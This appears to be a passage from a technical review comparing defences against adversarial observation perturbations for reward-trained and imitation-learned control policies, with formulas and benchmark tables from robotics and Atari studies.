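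Later work on VLA models also focuses on natural or random disturbances. *VLA-RFT* (2025) reports that reward fine-tuning helped a model cope with shifted objects, goals and robot positions. Its robustness test compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, so it doesn't separate the effect of reward from that of additional training. In *RobustVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue, however, that ordinary reward fine-tuning can adapt a model too closely to its training environment and leave it brittle under slight perturbations. Their tests use random observation and action noise, not attacks computed on the model.

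Differences in computing time also make the two copies hard to match. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the PPO training of Liu, Gao and colleagues as needing significantly more computing time than supervised fine-tuning. Giving both copies equal computing time would therefore give the supervised copy many more updates or demonstrations than it needs, while giving them equal numbers of examples would give the PPO copy much more computing time. Training each copy until its performance levels off seems the most reasonable compromise, as long as the experimenter reports the data and computing time each used.

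An adversarial version of this experiment would need few changes. OpenVLA divides each component of an action into 256 bins and predicts a bin as if it were a word. Both copies therefore produce the same kind of scores, so one action-changing loss works for both. The attacker should ignore the PPO copy's value estimator, because the supervised copy has none. The experimenter should also attack the original base model. If all three models fail under the same perturbations, the weakness probably comes from their shared pretraining, and neither fine-tuning method has removed it.

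## Whether defences close or reverse the gap

Korkmaz's ranking covers vanilla-trained policies, but an engineer who expects attacks would want to defend either kind of policy before using it. A gap between undefended policies matters little if a defence brings both kinds to the same level, and it could reverse if the best defences suit only one kind. Researchers developed most of these defences for policies trained on reward. Some need a simulator or a reward, and someone who clones from a fixed set of recordings may have neither.

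### Penalising sensitivity to small changes

Zhang and colleagues turned their bound on lost return into a defence by adding a penalty to the training loss for changes in the action probabilities within the budget. In their version for PPO, the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that is the same in every state. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the clean and perturbed distributions then reduces to a squared distance, and the penalty is proportional to

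$$\sum_s\,\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\tfrac12\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

where the sum runs over states from the policy's own play. The inner maximum is itself an attack. Training looks for the permitted observation that moves the mean furthest, then adjusts the weights so that it moves less. For a single action with a standard deviation of 0.1, a shift of 0.02 in the mean adds 0.02 to the sum, and a shift of 0.2 adds 2.

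For a DQN, the penalty acts on the action margin. If $a^*$ is the preferred action on the clean observation, the added term is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\,\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}.$$

The term falls as the smallest margin within the budget grows, and it stops falling once that margin exceeds $c$. A later method, RADIAL, computes upper and lower bounds on each Q-value over all permitted observations. It penalises overlap between the bounds of different actions, weighting each overlap by the difference between the actions' Q-values.

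Yamabe and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, apply the penalty more strongly at the start of an episode. They minimise

$$-J(\pi)+\lambda\,\max_\nu\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi\circ\nu(\cdot|s_t)\big),$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The weights follow from their bound on the attacker's gain, in which a change at step $t$ counts in proportion to $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. That fraction equals $\gamma^t+\gamma^{t+1}+\dots$, the total discounted weight of all the steps from $t$ onwards. A wrong action can affect every reward that comes after it, and an early one has more reward after it. Relaxing the penalty later in the episode leaves the policy freer to respond to fine differences between states.

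Yamabe and colleagues tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with a budget of 0.3 standard deviations per input. Their attacker tries to make the robot do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window that it learned to open. The table gives the attacker's reward under the most successful of six attacks, so lower is better for the defender:

| Attacker's goal | PPO, no defence | PPO, learned adversary | PPO, uniform penalty | PPO, time-discounted penalty |
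|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the window | 4,505 | 4,270 | 485 | 482 |
| Close the drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Open the faucet | 3,031 | 4,383 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Unlock the door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 787 | 691 |

The time-discounted penalty protected the policy in nine of the ten tasks but gave no protection when the attacker wanted the drawer closed, although Yamabe and colleagues describe both it and the uniform penalty as superior in all ten. The time-discounted penalty also gave a higher clean reward than the uniform one in every task, by 28.2 per cent on average, with a median gain of about 13 per cent. The largest gain, 96.5 per cent, came in the drawer task, so at least there the method traded robustness for clean performance.

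Training against an adversary did much worse in this experiment, probably because the adversary was trained to lower the victim's reward rather than to steer the victim to another task. Fan and colleagues likewise found that a smoothness penalty reduced the damage to safe controllers, while adversarial training protected them inconsistently.

### Training against an adversary

A smoothness penalty helps the policy choose the same action when its observation is slightly wrong, but it doesn't help the policy choose a plan that tolerates mistakes. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, give the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The narrow bridge is better when the agent can see clearly, but the wide one may be better in fog. An agent can learn this only if its training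 accounts for the harm false observations will do later.

The simplest way to include false observations in training is to attack the policy as it learns. Zhang and colleagues reported that this made training unstable in most environments or helped little against strong attacks. In an early attempt on Pong, Behzadan and Munir raised the score under attack from −21, the lowest possible, to −5.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* introduced a more systematic version, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It looks for a policy that solves

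$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\nu}\;J(\nu,\pi),$$

where $J(\nu,\pi)$ is the return when adversary $\nu$ alters the observations of policy $\pi$. A reinforcement-learning algorithm first trains the adversary to lower the return of the current policy. The adversary then stays fixed while the policy trains against it, and the two stages repeat. Both stages need the environment and its reward, and together they need about twice as much play as ordinary training.

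Nakanishi and colleagues remove the adversary's separate training. They use SAC, which reuses old play. What the adversary gains the policy loses, so for a fixed policy the adversary's value function is the policy's own with the sign reversed. SAC's critic, a Q-function, can therefore rate each false observation $x$ that the adversary might show in state $s$:

$$V(s,x)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\text{an entropy bonus}.$$

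The action comes from the false observation, but its value comes from the true state. In one version of the method, the adversary draws its observations with probability

$$\nu(x|s)\;\propto\;p(x|s)\,\exp\!\big(-V(s,x)/\alpha\big),$$

where $p$ is uniform over the permitted observations. Suppose there are only two, with values of 90 and 100. With $\alpha=5$, the adversary shows the more harmful one 88 per cent of the time, and with $\alpha=50$ only 55 per cent. A second version gives a fixed share of the probability to the worst observation that a gradient search can find and spreads the rest evenly. In both versions, training fits the Q-function on the assumption that this adversary will also act at every later step, which is how the cost of the narrow bridge can enter the policy's estimates.

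Nakanishi and colleagues compared ten methods on four simulated walking and running robots. Each cell below gives the clean return and then the lowest return under any of their attacks, which included several learned adversaries. The budgets are in the column headings:

| Policy | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | Ant (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 5,917 / −128 | 3,018 / 871 | 3,895 / 540 | 5,628 / −404 |
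| PPO, smoothness penalty | 5,613 / 2,839 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| PPO, ATLA | 5,082 / 3,504 | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
| SAC, no defence | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC, smoothness penalty | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
| SAC, new method, exponential weights | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |
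| SAC, new method, gradient search | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |

(Except on Walker2d, ATLA and the two versions of the new method also include a smoothness penalty.)

No defence is best on every task, even among policies trained on reward. The new method does best on HalfCheetah, where it trained on one million steps and ATLA on ten million, but it reduces SAC's clean return there by almost half. On Walker2d, SAC with only the smoothness penalty kept slightly more of its return than the new method did, and on Ant the best policy was PPO with the same penalty.

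On Hopper, SAC without a defence kept 2,979 points, more than any defended PPO policy. Comparing a defended clone with a single defended reward-trained policy could therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether that policy was trained with PPO or SAC.

These figures come from 20 episodes per attack on one network per method, the one with the median result among the training runs. One of the attacks also differed slightly between SAC and PPO, following the gradient of a Q-function for SAC and of a state-value estimate for PPO. Still, the defences raised returns on HalfCheetah and Ant from almost complete failure to several thousand points. An effect of that size could easily exceed a gap between undefended policies, although the size of Korkmaz's gap is unknown.

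### Defences for policies learned from demonstrations

The closest counterpart to ATLA for imitation is ARIL, which Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning*. It also alternates between training an agent and training an adversary. The agent receives an attacked observation at every step and learns to imitate an expert who is available during training. The adversary learns perturbations that make the agent choose wrongly. If $\ell$ measures the difference between two actions, and the expert $\pi_E$ sees the true state, one can write the idea as

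$$\min_\pi\,\max_\nu\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi\circ\nu}\Big[\ell\big(\pi(\nu(s)),\,\pi_E(s)\big)\Big].$$

The states come from the agent's play under attack, so the agent also learns what to do after the adversary has pushed it off course. Cloned policies are usually criticised for not learning this. The method needs no reward, but like DAgger, it needs an environment to act in and an expert that can supply an action for any state the agent reaches.

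Wang and colleagues tested ARIL on several simulated control tasks from the DM Control Suite. They report that it was more robust than other imitation methods under both sensory attacks, which alter the observation, and physical attacks. This supports ARIL as a defence for imitation, but the comparison included only imitation methods, so it cannot show whether a defended imitator is as robust as a defended policy trained on reward.

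*Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness* (Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) applies a smoothness condition to GAIL. A function is locally Lipschitz if, near a given input, its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The approach is similar to Zhang and colleagues' penalty.

The defences differ in what they need during training:

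| Defence | Needs an environment? | Needs a reward? | Needs an expert on call? | Possible with fixed recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | No | No | No | Yes |
| Time-discounted penalty | No | No | No | Yes, if they keep the time step |
| ATLA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nakanishi and colleagues' method | Yes, for SAC's own play | Yes | No | Not as designed |
| ARIL | Yes | No | Yes | No |

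(The first two rows describe the penalty alone, since PPO and DQN need an environment and a reward with or without it.)

GAIL and online IQ-Learn produce a substitute reward during training, which an adversary could learn to minimise. If the substitute is inaccurate, the adversary will learn to cause the wrong failures, and the policy will learn to resist those.

For a clone, the smoothness penalty carries over almost unchanged:

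$$L_{BC}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|\hat s)\big)\Big].$$

The penalty covers only the expert's states, but for a good clone these are nearly the same as the states that count in Yamabe and colleagues' bound. The clone should also be closest to the expert's states early in the episode, when the bound's weights are largest.

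The penalty may even work better for clones than for DQNs. Suppose $c$ is 0.1 and the two best moves in a Pong position differ in true value by 0.005. The Bellman loss pulls the DQN's margin towards 0.005, while the penalty pushes it above 0.1 for every permitted observation. The network cannot satisfy both, so either its value estimates become inaccurate or its choice of move stays fragile. A clone isn't trained to match true values, so it avoids this conflict. Korkmaz reported that adversarially trained policies learn inaccurate state-action values, which fits this argument, but nobody appears to have tested whether clones gain more from the penalty.

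Clones have their own difficulty when the expert acted differently on two similar recorded observations. If the observations differ by less than $2\varepsilon$ in every component, an attacker can replace either with the same false observation, so no policy can reliably choose the expert's action in both cases. If the two actions have nearly equal values, a DQN would lose almost no return by choosing one of them for both observations, but the cloning loss treats that choice as an error on one of the observations.

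Imitation also limits how far a defence can change the plan. An expert with a clear view will normally take the narrow bridge. A smoothed clone will take it too, and so will an ARIL agent unless the expert allows for the attack. A policy trained on reward against an adversary can discover the wide bridge without a demonstration. If defences favour reward-trained policies, the advantage should be largest in tasks like this one, where the best plan under attack differs from the best plan without it.

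### Shifted, blurred and brightened images

Korkmaz objects that these defences protect against one kind of change at the expense of others. For the 2023 paper, Korkmaz trained double DQNs on Atari games with no defence, with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, and with RADIAL. She then altered the images in simple ways that required no knowledge of the policy. The impacts below are averages over ten runs, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (total loss):

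| Change to the image | BankHeist: vanilla / penalty / RADIAL | Pong: vanilla / penalty / RADIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 / 0.881 / 0.959 | 0.996 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.984 / 0.960 / 1.000 | 0.962 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 / 0.003 / 0.985 | 1.000 / 0.805 / 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.992 | 0.990 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
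| Change of perspective | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.996 / 0.992 / 1.000 |

The changes were small (the BankHeist picture, for example, turned by only 1.4 degrees), but they ruined nearly every policy. That leaves little room for a defended policy to do worse than a vanilla-trained one, and the largest such difference is 0.038, for compression artefacts on Pong. Blur, by contrast, ruined the vanilla-trained BankHeist policy but hardly affected the one with the penalty.

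Korkmaz's claim depends on a second experiment that varied the strength of the changes. When she added between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness, the adversarially trained policy lost almost all of its performance and the vanilla-trained one lost very little. She reports that vanilla-trained policies were also more robust across a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression. These tests are better than the table because differences between policies can show up when the changes are moderate.

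She explains the result by arguing that training focused on high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, leaves a policy more vulnerable at other frequencies. This is consistent with her earlier finding that the smallest successful perturbations of defended policies lie at lower frequencies. The size of the training budget may also contribute. A penalty with a budget of one grey level covers a uniform brightening of one grey level but gives no guarantee for a brightening of 3.1. Training with larger budgets, or with brightened images, might remove some of the weakness.

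Korkmaz's 2024 sequel, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, repeats the claim about natural changes and adds that defended policies generalise less well than standard ones. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply. Yamabe and colleagues cite the 2023 paper in support of the narrower point that adversarial training helps only against the kind of attack it is designed for.

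The objection concerns double DQNs, so it is unclear whether a clone with the same penalty would develop the same weakness. Cloning offers an easy partial remedy, because an engineer can blur, shift and brighten the recorded images and keep the expert's action as the label, provided the change would not alter the correct action. The cloned CARLA agent trained on such images. Reward-trained policies can also train on altered images, so this remedy alone does not favour either kind of policy.

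### Comparing defended policies of both kinds

No published study appears to have defended policies of both kinds and attacked them under matched conditions. In the nearest comparison, Zhang and colleagues compared their own DQN, trained on reward with the smoothness penalty, with a defended clone of a reward-trained policy. Mirman, Fischer and their colleagues had made the clone by training a second network to predict a DQN's actions. They used a certified defence from image classification, which aims to guarantee that the prediction stays the same under any perturbation within the budget. Zhang and colleagues report that their DQN performed better in most environments.

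That result favours the reward-trained policy, but the two networks differed in their defences as well as their training signals. Certified training can greatly reduce a network's clean performance, and a clone of a DQN will rarely play better than the DQN it copies. Zhang and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to extend the cloning approach to continuous actions, so the comparison doesn't cover robotics.

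A better-controlled test would add the smoothness penalty to both a DQN and its clone, with the same budget. Using the same $\lambda$ for both would not make the defences equally strong, because the two penalties are in different units. The experimenter would have to train each policy at many values of $\lambda$ and plot return under attack against clean return. If the clone's curve lay below the DQN's at every level of clean return, the defence would not have closed the gap. If the curves crossed, which policy did better under attack would depend on how much clean return the engineer was willing to give up.
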